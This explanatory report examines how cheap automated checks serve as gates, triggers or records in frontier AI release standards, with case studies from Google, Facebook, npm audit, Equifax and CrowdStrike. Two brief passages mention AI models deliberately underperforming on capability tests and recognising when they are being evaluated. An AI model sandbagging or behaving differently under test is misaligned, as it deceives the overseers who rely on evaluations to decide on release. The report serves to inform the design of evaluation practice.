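# Cheap automated checks in release standards for frontier AI models

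## What a cheap narrow check is and what a pass tells you

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Companies that build such models test them before release. Some tests run overnight from a script, while others occupy specialists for weeks. A release standard is a set of written conditions that a model has to meet before its developer lets others use it. Anyone who writes one has to choose which tests to require and decide how much to believe the results.

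A cheap narrow check is an automated test that costs little to run and looks for one specified fault or property. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) can serve as one. It is a fixed set of questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest an attacker. A program asks the model the questions, grades the answers and reports the percentage it got right.

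A full evaluation is a costly investigation in which experts try hard to draw out a model's abilities and faults. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes one design in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). One group of biology novices gets access to the model, a second has only ordinary online resources, and both attempt the same technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen. The gap between the groups' success rates estimates how much the model would add to a real attempt. WMDP cannot measure whether a model's knowledge helps a novice succeed, which is mainly what the trial is meant to test.

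"Fault" here covers both a habit of answering forbidden questions and an ability to help with weapons, if the developer has no safeguards for it. So a model passes a check for dangerous knowledge by scoring low.

### Gate, trigger or record

A check can do three jobs in a release process. As a gate, it blocks the release when the model fails. For example, a developer might refuse to ship any model that answers more than 2% of a list of forbidden questions. As a trigger, it determines only whether the model needs a more thorough evaluation. Experts might examine a model only if it scores well above its predecessor on a biology benchmark. As recorded information, it gives others a result to read but doesn't block the release or trigger further evaluation. SB 53 uses results this way when it requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish summaries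 of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law doesn't set a score that a model has to reach.

The same test can serve as a gate, a trigger or a published score, but its errors have different consequences in each use. A false alarm at a gate delays a sound model. A false alarm from a trigger means the developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation. It is much worse for a trigger to miss a fault, because the developer then skips the one investigation that might have exposed it. An error in a published score, in either direction, does little harm unless readers overestimate what the score shows.

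### Passes, failures and error rates

A miss is a case in which the fault is present and the check passes. A false alarm is a case in which the fault is absent and the check fails. Suppose that 10% of releases have a certain fault, and that a check catches 60% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Share faulty |
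|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check fails | 60 | 45 | 105 | 57% |
| Check passes | 40 | 855 | 895 | 4.5% |
| All releases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

If 10% of models are faulty, and a check fails 60% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, a failure raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 57%, while a pass lowers it to about 4.5%. A failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 12 (60% over 5%), and a pass divides them by only 2.4 (95% over 40%). With a weaker check that catches 20% of faulty models and still fails 5% of sound ones, a failure raises the chance to 31%, but a pass lowers it only to 8.6%.

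This asymmetry is common but not universal. If a check has miss rate m and false alarm rate f, a failure multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − m)/f, and a pass divides them by (1 − f)/m. For any check that does better than guessing (m + f below 1), a failure shifts the odds more than a pass exactly when m is larger than f. Narrow checks tend to miss more often than they raise false alarms, because each one tests only a small part of a model's behaviour and can't detect faults elsewhere.

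Some checks are more reliable when they pass a run than when they fail it. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that automatically scores AI agents on tasks with live online tools, compares 975 automatic verdicts with human ones. The human annotators confirmed 488 of the 514 automatic passes, about 95%, so a pass was strong evidence that a run was good. They overturned 230 of the 461 automatic failures, so a failed run was about as likely to be good as bad. The scorer missed 10% of the runs that people judged bad and raised a false alarm on 32% of those they judged good. The benchmark's designers wanted this bias because they would rather underrate an agent than credit it with work it had not done.

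*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar bias toward false alarms in AI scanners that read test transcripts for defects in the tests themselves. Wherever human reviewers confirmed a type of defect, the scanners had also flagged it at elevated rates. But in several cases they also flagged a large share of transcripts in which people saw little or nothing wrong. Some of those flags were for Python packages that the test's designers had left out on purpose. If a standard lets an automated failure block a release, people therefore need to recheck a sample of the verdicts to measure the false alarm rate.

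Both results also depend on how common the fault was before the check. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the more a doctor can trust a negative test and the less a positive one. If only 1% of releases had the fault, the check that catches 60% would leave a chance of 0.4% after a pass and 11% after a failure. The chance after a pass would be low mainly because it was only 1% before anyone ran the check.

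The rates in these examples are invented. For a real check on a frontier model, the catch rate is probably the hardest number to get, because measuring it requires models known to have the fault.

A model can also pass for reasons unrelated to the property being checked. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is safe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are labelled "unsafe". The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right, and gives no separate credit for correctly leaving safe records unflagged. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models in the comparison, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A pass mark of 0.65 would have passed this program and failed those five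 models.

A low score on a check for dangerous abilities may not mean that the model lacks them, because it may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. Saturation and evaluation awareness also become bigger problems as models improve. A test is saturated when new models all score so high that it no longer rules anything out, and evaluation awareness is when a model recognises that it is being tested.

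### What 300 clean answers show

Many checks run a list of prompts and count the bad answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting no bad answers in 300 prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So after 300 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no bad answers, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death.

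A model that answers five million prompts a day and fails on 1% of them would give 50,000 bad answers daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume to compare models. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures in use.

Enlarging a test set lowers the upper limit on the failure rate only slowly. Getting it down to one in a million takes three million prompts with no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts. Language models in service handle billions of queries a day. Even a very large test can miss rare failures. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested new models by having them generate new responses to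 past users' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would appear is about one in ten.

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings each of ten questions are closer to ten independent prompts than to 300. Test designers also choose difficult prompts on purpose, which helps them find faults but distorts any estimate of how often the faults occur. Williams and colleagues measured this distortion using kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. They checked whether the tests had predicted the direction of each change. OpenAI's deliberately challenging prompts did so correctly 54%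 of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations.

Asking each question only once also hides failures, because a model's answers vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave models the same prompts repeatedly and found failures in every configuration, at a rate of about 5.5% even with the randomness setting at zero. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few repetitions and settled at a higher level with more.

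Some methods extract more information from a small sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of stages to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour. The method might first find the tenth of prompts that draw the longest replies, then search similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three stages reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. For runaway replies, the method produced estimates from as few as 200 queries. But the probability applies to artificial prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as the rate in actual use.

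### Forty gates

False alarms add up when a model must pass many checks. If there are 40 independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a sound model passes them all with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the checks block 87% of sound releases. To keep that total at 10%, each check would need a false alarm rate of only about 0.26%. Real checks overlap, and the total is lower if the same sound models fail several checks at once. With complete overlap, it would be 5%.

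Using the forty checks as triggers does not solve the problem, because they would send 87% of sound models to a full evaluation. The developer might as well fully evaluate every model without maintaining the checks.

In the table above, 45 of the 105 failures, or 43%, are false alarms that someone would still have to deal with. Google limits unhelpful warnings from its automated code checks to 10%, so it would not keep a check like this one. To meet a 10% limit, the check's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%.

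### How developers combine cheap and costly tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a sequence of assessments that runs from cheap to costly, though developers often overlap the steps. The first, a relative capability assessment, compares the new model with one the developer already considers safe enough. It uses mostly automated benchmarks and takes days. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop there.

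Otherwise, the next step is a bottleneck assessment. Experts first identify something that holds would-be attackers back, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and then test whether the model makes up for it. They use both benchmarks and red teaming, in which specialists attack the model to provoke harmful behaviour. For a model near a threshold of concern, this can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can turn to a threat simulation, which plays through large parts of an attack, as in the trial with biology novices. Simulations take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

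In this scheme, the cheap tests mostly serve to trigger deeper testing. Many developers decide in advance how large a jump in scores will prompt it, however distant the danger seems. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt it, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Developers may also choose to send too many models for further assessment rather than too few, because missing an ability is worse than running an extra evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) proposes a similar order for hacking abilities, with training compute as the first signal, followed by benchmark comparisons with a reference model. It adds that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

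This approach is weakest for models that trigger no further testing. Models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad benchmarks "typically bypass" the assessments, because developers treat the early screening as enough evidence of lower risk. That seems right for a model far behind the leaders, which was unlikely to have a dangerous ability in the first place, but the reasoning is weaker closer to the frontier. The same report acknowledges that two models can perform alike on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, risky field, and that a new way of helping with laboratory work could justify thorough testing whatever the general scores are. The report is also the industry's account of its own practice, often describes what developers "may" do, and gives no miss rate for the screening step.

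### Whether a check is worth having

The value of a check is the expected harm it prevents, minus its running cost, the burden of its false alarms, and the harm that results when people drop other scrutiny because the check passed. This rule is the reference's own illustration, not an established formula.

It is easy to forget to subtract for the scrutiny that reviewers drop after a pass, but research on cancer screening suggests that this loss can be large. Radiologists often read mammograms with software that marks suspicious spots. In the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed many when it marked the wrong place or nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, call this pattern over-reliance. It may also occur in clinics. *Improved Cancer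 Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from the software and a significant drop in the radiologists' sensitivity. A radiologist who sees no mark is in much the same position as a reviewer who sees a pass. We can only guess how strong the effect is among people who approve AI models, so the example below assumes a size for it.

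Suppose 10% of a developer's releases have a serious fault, and each fault that reaches the public does $50 million of harm. A broad expert review catches 70% of faulty models. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are faulty and the review misses 30 of them.

Now the developer adds the weak check from earlier, which catches 20% of faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. Each run costs $1,000, and each false alarm costs $200,000 in delay. If the check and the review err independently, then per 1,000 releases the check catches 20 faulty models, 14 of which the review would have caught anyway. Catching the other six is a gain of $300,000 per release.

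Suppose reviewers relax when they see a pass, and catch only 50% of the faulty models that passed instead of 70%. Eighty faulty models per 1,000 releases pass the check. Reviewers would have missed 24 of them at the 70% rate, but now miss 40. Those 16 extra faults cost an average of $800,000 per release.

| Per release | Review unchanged | Review relaxed after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
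| Running cost | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| False alarms | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Scrutiny dropped | $0 | −$800,000 |
| Value of the check | +$290,000 | −$510,000 |

A nearly free check has raised the number of faulty releases from 30 to 40 per 1,000. The rule leaves out the money a shorter review saves, but that saving would have to be about $545,000 for every model that passed to make up the loss. The check already does net harm once the reviewers' catch rate on passed models drops below about 63%.

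If the check caught 60% of faulty models instead of 20%, it would still be worth about $490,000 per release even with the relaxed review, because fewer faulty models would pass and reach the reviewers. In all these cases, the check's value depends mainly on its catch rate and on how much review follows a pass, and hardly at all on its running cost. A standard that requires a check should therefore also specify how much review a passing model still gets.

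When a check serves as a trigger for review, models that pass it get less scrutiny by design. If a pass cancelled the review altogether, all 80 faulty models that passed the weak check would reach the public, 56 more than under a full review. That is tolerable only where faults are rare or the trigger misses very few of them.

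## How Google and Facebook chose their automated code checks

Google and Facebook run cheap, narrow checks thousands of times a day on the code changes their engineers propose. Engineers at both companies have described which checks their colleagues ignored and which led to fixes.

Most of these checks are static analysis, the automated inspection of program code without running it. Programmers call the simplest tools of this kind linters. A linter compares code with known bad patterns, such as this one in Java:

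```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // wrong
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // right
```

The function stops the program if its first argument is missing and shows the second as an error message. On the first line, a programmer has swapped the two, so the function checks for the message instead. Because the message is never missing, the function never stops the program. A linter can find this mistake from that line alone.

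It would miss the bug in these two lines from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library:

```c
revtm = X509_gmtime_adj(NULL, 0);
i = revtm->length + 1;
```

The function on the first line sometimes returns nothing, which makes the second line fail. To find this bug, a tool has to follow the function through several others that it calls. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Infer, Facebook's more powerful analysis tool, found the bug in a trace of 61 steps. Neither tool would flag `age > 18` in a program that should also admit 18-year-olds, because nothing in the code states that rule.

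### Google's three failed attempts

Google's first large experiment used FindBugs, a Java bug finder written by two academics. From 2006, it ran on the whole codebase every night and listed its findings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard, which was not part of their normal work and mixed old warnings with new ones.

A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of those they reviewed, but fixed only 640. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, many of the bugs were real, but a significant fraction did not matter enough to fix.

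In its third attempt, Google posted the warnings as comments in code review, where a second engineer reads each change before it enters the codebase. It dropped this approach in 2011. Users had lost confidence in the tool because of unwanted warnings, and personal settings could cause two people looking at the same change to see different warnings. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers still ran FindBugs, 20 of them just once.

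Tricorder, the platform that succeeded, shows its warnings during code review, as the third attempt did, so timing alone can't explain why it worked. Unlike the third attempt, it shows everyone on a project the same warnings, by default mostly on lines the author has just changed, and it gives each check an owner who has to keep unwanted warnings below a limit.

### Rules for admitting, promoting and retiring checks

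Google's limit applies to what its engineers call effective false positives, meaning warnings that a developer chooses not to act on, whether or not the warning is correct. A correct warning counts against the check if the developer misunderstands it and moves on, while a mistaken warning doesn't count if the developer improves the code anyway.

The company sets stricter conditions for a check that can stop a build, the step that turns source code into a working program:

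| | Warning at code review | Error that blocks the build |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Any engineer can understand it | Easy to understand |
| Repair | Clear guidance, though it may take some thought | Easy, and automatic where possible |
| Unwanted warnings | Under 10% | None |
| Subject | Anything with a significant effect on code quality | Correctness only, never style |
| Speed | Usually within 5 to 10 minutes | Adds less than 5% to build time |

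Sadowski and colleagues add that a warning should appear with "a small but noticeable frequency", because if it is very common, the code it flags probably isn't causing real problems. Before adding a check, they run it on existing code and inspect a sample of the results by hand.

A new check that blocks builds would badly disrupt work if the codebase already contained hundreds of violations, so Google fixes those first. The team responsible runs the check over all the company's code, generates fixes and sends them to each project's owners for approval. The team makes the check block builds only after the old violations are gone. In a survey of developers who received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them and 2% responded negatively. Google removed warnings that didn't stop the build from its C++ and Java builds because developers ignored them.

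Tricorder shows a "Not useful" button next to each warning, and the team that runs it uses the clicks to decide which checks to disable. The team divides the clicks on that button by all clicks that express a judgement, including those that request a fix or apply an automatic one. In 2015, the team put a check on probation if this rate reached 10% and might switch it off at once if the rate exceeded 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors improved them, and it rarely removed a check permanently. The team could also disable a check that used too much computing power or had faults nobody repaired.

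*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* notes in a footnote that one of the engineers initially chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it matches the limit at other companies and seems to keep developers satisfied.

The clicks also provide little evidence. When Sadowski and colleagues measured Tricorder, it produced about 93,000 findings a day, which drew 716 requests for a fix and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most findings concerned unchanged lines and never appeared in a review, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone read. Engineers who dislike a warning may ignore it. More importantly for a release standard, nobody can click on a bug that the check missed, so a check that catches only one in twenty of the bugs it looks for stays in use if it never annoys anyone.

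That suits Google because automated tests and human reviewers check the same code, and the company can fix most of its services with little effort after release.

The system also controlled check proliferation, in which checks build up until their alarms crowd out useful work. Tricorder had about 30 analysers in 2015 and 146 in January 2018. Error Prone, a single analyser for Java, grew from just over 80 checks to 733. Yet the share of "Not useful" clicks appears to have fallen from around 5% in late 2014 to about 3%, calculated with the same formula. Engineers evidently tolerate hundreds of checks if each one rarely raises a needless alarm.

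Projects without Google's volume of click feedback have to be stricter when they first adopt a check. OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain audit design*, the rules of an open-source project for monitoring software, treats every check as a burden on contributors and maintainers. The project trusts a new check only after someone has given it a deliberately broken input and seen the check reject it. It also lists what its checks don't cover, so that nobody assumes those areas have passed. Testing with a broken input takes almost no effort and gives at least some evidence about what a check misses, which Google's button can't provide.

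### What Facebook's comparison shows

Facebook first ran Infer every night over the whole code of its Android app. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 issues from the results and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the share of reported issues that developers fixed rose above 70%. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a keynote about the work, dates the comparison to 2014. Facebook released Infer publicly the following year and reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

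Developers told the team that an overnight report forced them to stop their current work and recall a different, often unrelated problem. During review, they already had the relevant code in mind.

The gap is far too wide to be luck, even with so few issues in the first group. It is good evidence that the same analysis can be useless in one setting and valuable in another. But Facebook didn't assign issues to the two settings at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the issues' age and relevance. The overnight run covered old code, while the review comments concerned code that the developer had just written. Old bugs may also matter less, since the serious ones tend to come to light through tests or crashes. Google found a similar pattern in a survey about one set of errors, where developers called 74% of those that stopped a build "real problems",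 but only 21% of those found in code already checked in.

A fix rate also doesn't measure how much harm a check prevents. Developers may clear a warning because that is easier than disputing it, especially when a colleague is about to approve the change.

By Google's definition, nearly 100% of Infer's overnight warnings were effective false positives, compared with up to 30% at review. The team believed that fewer than 20% were false in the strict sense, and the analysis was the same in both settings. So whether a check meets a limit like Google's depends partly on where people see its results. Infer would also have exceeded the 10% limit at review, but Facebook still counted it a success. Infer looked for crashes in mobile apps, which are harder to repair after release because users have to download the new version.

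*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* explains that the company accepts even more false alarms for security and privacy faults. The company also counts the known misses among these faults, meaning those that its security tool, Zoncolan, failed to report but that were later found another way. It had counted about 11 at publication, but the true number is unknown and could be higher.

### Correct warnings that users reject

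A correct check can still fail if programmers don't believe it. One Google check warned programmers when they passed too many values to a text-formatting function that accepted only `%s` as a placeholder. About once a week, someone reported the warning as a mistake. The check was right each time, and the complaints stopped only when the team rewrote the message to mention `%s`.

Coverity, which sells a bug finder, met more stubborn resistance. Its staff showed one customer code that wrote beyond the end of an array, a classic cause of corrupted memory. The programmer insisted that the C standard allowed it, and after a heated argument proposed that they agree to disagree. By 2010 the company had abandoned some analyses because their reports were too hard to follow. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program interfere with each other, because the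 errors were harder to explain than to find. In its experience, when more than 30% of reports were false alarms, users were apt to stop reading carefully and dismiss real bugs too.

Some customers also objected to improvements in the tool. One had halved its roughly 2,400 reported errors when a new version raised the count to 3,600, and the manager was furious. Some customers refused to upgrade shortly before a release, most often those that used the tool as a gate. A team whose release depends on a check has a reason to keep an older version that reports fewer errors.

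The dispute over npm audit was about warnings that followed the tool's rules correctly but were irrelevant in context. JavaScript programs typically use code from hundreds of packages, which npm installs. The audit command compares those packages with a list of known security flaws. npm introduced the command in 2018 to protect open-source developers and made it run automatically after every installation. That summer, The Register (2018) reported that 51% of all audits found at least one flaw and 11% found a critical one.

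For *npm audit*, Abramov (2021) created an empty project with a popular starter kit that he helped maintain and got five warnings, two of them rated "high". The warnings referred to three flaws, each of which let an attacker slow a program with specially crafted input. But the affected packages ran only on the developer's own computer, while it prepared a web page. One package read a settings file that lists the browsers a site supports. An attacker who could edit that file would already control the machine and could do more harm than slowing it down.

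Abramov judged that over 99% of warnings were false alarms "in many situations", after spending several hours reading those that users had sent to his project over a few months. This is one maintainer's judgement of one kind of software. *CAPE* (2026) used a narrower measure in 30 projects, whether the application could ever reach the flawed code. It could not for 43% of 6,138 reported flaws, or 53% of those in JavaScript and TypeScript.

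The warnings also changed behaviour in ways that didn't improve security. Abramov describes packages that copy their dependencies into their own files, which makes them start faster but also hides the copied code from the audit. When he tried the tool's forced repair, it replaced a main component with a three-year-old version that had real flaws. Goldberg, who maintains JavaScript packages, wrote in 2024 that he was still receiving such reports, that none he had seen pointed to a real vulnerability, and that maintainers were learning to ignore reports because of them.

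The tool can reasonably be defended, because it can't determine how each program uses a package, and a flaw that is harmless on a developer's computer may be serious on a public website. GitHub's *RFC* proposed letting maintainers mark warnings as irrelevant. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant pointed out that maintainers, unlike neutral reporters, have a strong incentive to do so without looking closely, because every warning brings them complaints.

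Attackers can also get in through development tools, as Abramov concedes. npm runs a package's installation scripts with the user's full privileges before any program calls the package, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). So flawed or hostile code can do damage even if the finished application never runs it. GitHub has also built the audit's findings into its service for automatic security updates, as *Unlocking security updates for transitive dependencies with npm* (2023) describes.

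This defence is a better argument for having the list of flaws than for showing all of it to every beginner after every installation. Techzine's *Security warnings in ‘npm audit’ are distracting developers* reported that npm's original developers agreed the tool needed improvement.

### Whether automatic sorting changes the economics

Software can now remove many irrelevant warnings before anyone reads them. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested a tool that checks whether a program actually calls the flawed function. In 12 projects written in Go, the tool cut the number of reported flaws from 121 to 31. The method needs a database that lists the flawed function, which Go has but most other languages lack.

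Language models could fill that gap by reading the descriptions of flaws together with the code, and they could also draft repairs. Suppose a model filtered those 121 warnings, keeping 90% of the 31 relevant ones and discarding 95% of the other 90. Developers would have about 32 warnings to read, of which 14% would be irrelevant. The model would also discard three real flaws, which developers would never see.

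Sorting of this kind would make noisy checks practical, including some that Google would have rejected. It would reduce false alarms but miss some real flaws, and misses are harder to notice. A sorting model would therefore need its own test on flaws already known to be real, much like OpenTelemetry's broken input.

### What carries over to AI models

Release standards for AI models can easily adopt some of these practices. They can set stricter requirements for checks that can block a release than for checks that only provide information, and they can require proof that a new check catches the fault in a model known to have it. Developers can also run checks while a model is still in training, when it is easier to change course than in the week before launch.

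The main difference between checks on code and checks on AI models is that a code warning can point to the place that needs fixing. Every Tricorder warning comes with a location, usually a file and line, and often a ready-made repair. Google excludes general scores of code complexity from Tricorder because a score doesn't identify what the programmer should change. Many checks on AI models produce that kind of result. If a model answers 3% of forbidden questions, or its biology score jumps, there is often no line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, which may change other behaviour, or add safeguards around it. Faults in the test environment are an exception, since an engineer can find an open network connection and close it. For most faults in the model itself, a failed check is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a guide to repair.

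Google's tolerance for missed faults doesn't transfer well to frontier AI models either. It depends on faults being easy to fix after release, and a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Facebook accepts more false alarms when checking for security faults and keeps a running count of the faults it misses. This approach is a better guide for severe dangers.

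AI developers also have far less data for tuning their checks. Tricorder examined about 50,000 code changes a day in 2018. If a check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that releases ten models a year would see a false alarm about once every two years, so it could not manage the check by counting complaints.

Google's engineers could judge their own checks because they benefited from working code and management usually didn't require them to use the tools. An AI developer, by contrast, benefits when its model passes. If the developer could get checks removed by clicking "Not useful", it might start with the ones its models fail, so a release standard should leave that decision to someone with no stake in the release.

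## Equifax and CrowdStrike: when a passed check misled

Google can count the warnings its engineers reject but has no similar way to count the bugs its checks miss. Equifax and CrowdStrike learned what their checks had missed from the damage that followed. In March 2017, Equifax, a US credit reporting company, scanned its systems for a dangerous flaw and found nothing, although one of its public websites had it. In July 2024, an automated validator at CrowdStrike, which sells security software, approved a file that crashed millions of computers. These two cases can't show how often such checks fail, because nobody investigates a check that passed something correctly. But both led to investigations that explain much of what went wrong.

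### The scan at Equifax

Apache Struts is free software for building web applications. On March 8, 2017, the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team warned Equifax and others about a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands on a server. A patch was available the same day. According to NAFCU (2018), a credit union association, former Equifax chief executive Richard Smith later testified that the company had sent staff a notice to install the patch.

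The staff who should have installed the patch never received the notice because Equifax had used an out-of-date mailing list, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The flaw therefore remained on the online dispute portal, where consumers contested errors in their credit records.

As a backstop, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw on March 15, but the scan didn't detect it on the portal. Outsiders had already found it there on March 10 with their own scan and confirmed that they could run commands.

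The usual explanation is that Equifax's scanner tested the top level of each website, while Struts ran in a directory below it. At least one other scanner had this gap at first. Rapid7's *Apache Struts Vulnerability (CVE-2017-5638) Protection* (2017) describes a check, announced on March 9, that tested only a site's root address. The next day the company added a second check for pages ending in `.action`, the default for Struts:

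```
https://example.com/                       first check
https://example.com/dispute/start.action   second check
```

Even then, some customers might have had to direct the scanner to specific paths. A clean result from the first check meant only that the scanner had not found the flaw at the root address.

Attackers took data for about 76 days, from May 13 until Equifax discovered them on July 29, and ran roughly 9,000 database queries. GAO reported at least 145.5 million victims in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. The count later reached 148 million, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an inquiry by the committee's Republican staff. Equifax eventually agreed to a $575 million settlement with federal and state authorities.

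### How much of the breach was the scanner's fault

If the scan had found the flaw, Equifax could have patched the portal about two months before the theft began. But the scan was needed only because the patching had already failed, and both failures suggest that Equifax didn't know where it ran Struts. With a reliable inventory, staff could have compared the list of Struts servers with the servers they had patched and the addresses they had scanned, and either comparison would have shown that the portal had been missed.

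Other failures determined how long the attackers stayed and how much they took. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but the device needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic. GAO reports that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House committee reports that Equifax went 19 months without a valid one. Either way, the device was letting encrypted traffic through uninspected when the attackers arrived. Staff renewed the certificate in July and soon noticed the intrusion. They would probably have caught the attackers much earlier if they had renewed it on time. The House committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

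The portal was associated with three databases. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get into 48 more, which was possible because Equifax hadn't isolated its databases from one another. Equifax also didn't limit how often anyone could query them. GAO based this account largely on what Equifax and its consultant reported, and didn't test the company's security itself.

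The scanner missed a flaw it was meant to detect, and the traffic monitor had stopped examining encrypted traffic. Staff saw no alarm in either case.

### The file that CrowdStrike's validator approved

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that monitors a computer for attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the computer. CrowdStrike often sends the sensor new content files, which contain patterns to look for, without changing the sensor's code.

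CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while field 21 contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to inspect the value. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in field 21. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

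TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were stuck in a restart loop. By July 29, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

The fault had survived several rounds of testing and use:

| What went well | Why it didn't expose the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
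| Stress test | Its pattern matched any value |
| Earlier live releases | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Content Validator, on the July 19 file | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) correctly reports that the earlier releases "performed as expected in production". But none of them had used field 21, so no number of such successes could have shown that the field worked.

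Four passes are no stronger evidence than one if the checks all make the same errors. The check from the start of this report catches 60% of faulty releases and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If 10% of releases are faulty, one pass lowers the chance of a fault to 4.5%, and four independent passes lower it to about 0.35%. If all four checks miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, the chance stays at 4.5%. CrowdStrike was in a worse position, because none of its four checks could detect this fault.

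Nobody had tested the new file in the component that would read it. CrowdStrike had tested the pattern type when it was new, then relied on the validator to check later files. Each new sensor release also goes through Microsoft's certification programme, but with the content files current at the time, so the certificate couldn't cover a file written months later.

CrowdStrike also did not use a staged rollout, which would have sent the file to a small group of machines first. The sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it a relevant notification, so a small trial would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

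CrowdStrike has since changed both the product and its checks. The sensor now confirms that a value exists before reading it, and the software that builds the sensor compares the two field counts. Automated tests use a specific pattern in every field of every type. The company also tests each new file before release, sends it out in stages with a wait between them, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and its quality process.

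### The two misses need different remedies

Equifax's scanner seems to have looked for the right flaw in the wrong place, which broader coverage would have fixed. CrowdStrike's validator examined the right file, but compared it with the 21 fields in the definition instead of the 20 values that the sensor's code supplied. Running the validator more often or on more files would not have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike needed to test what the sensor did, most simply by loading the file into a real one.

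AI developers can make both mistakes. A list of forbidden questions in English may miss a fault that appears only in other languages. If a developer uses the same model to write test questions and grade the answers, anything that model doesn't recognise as dangerous may be missing from the questions and go unnoticed in the answers.

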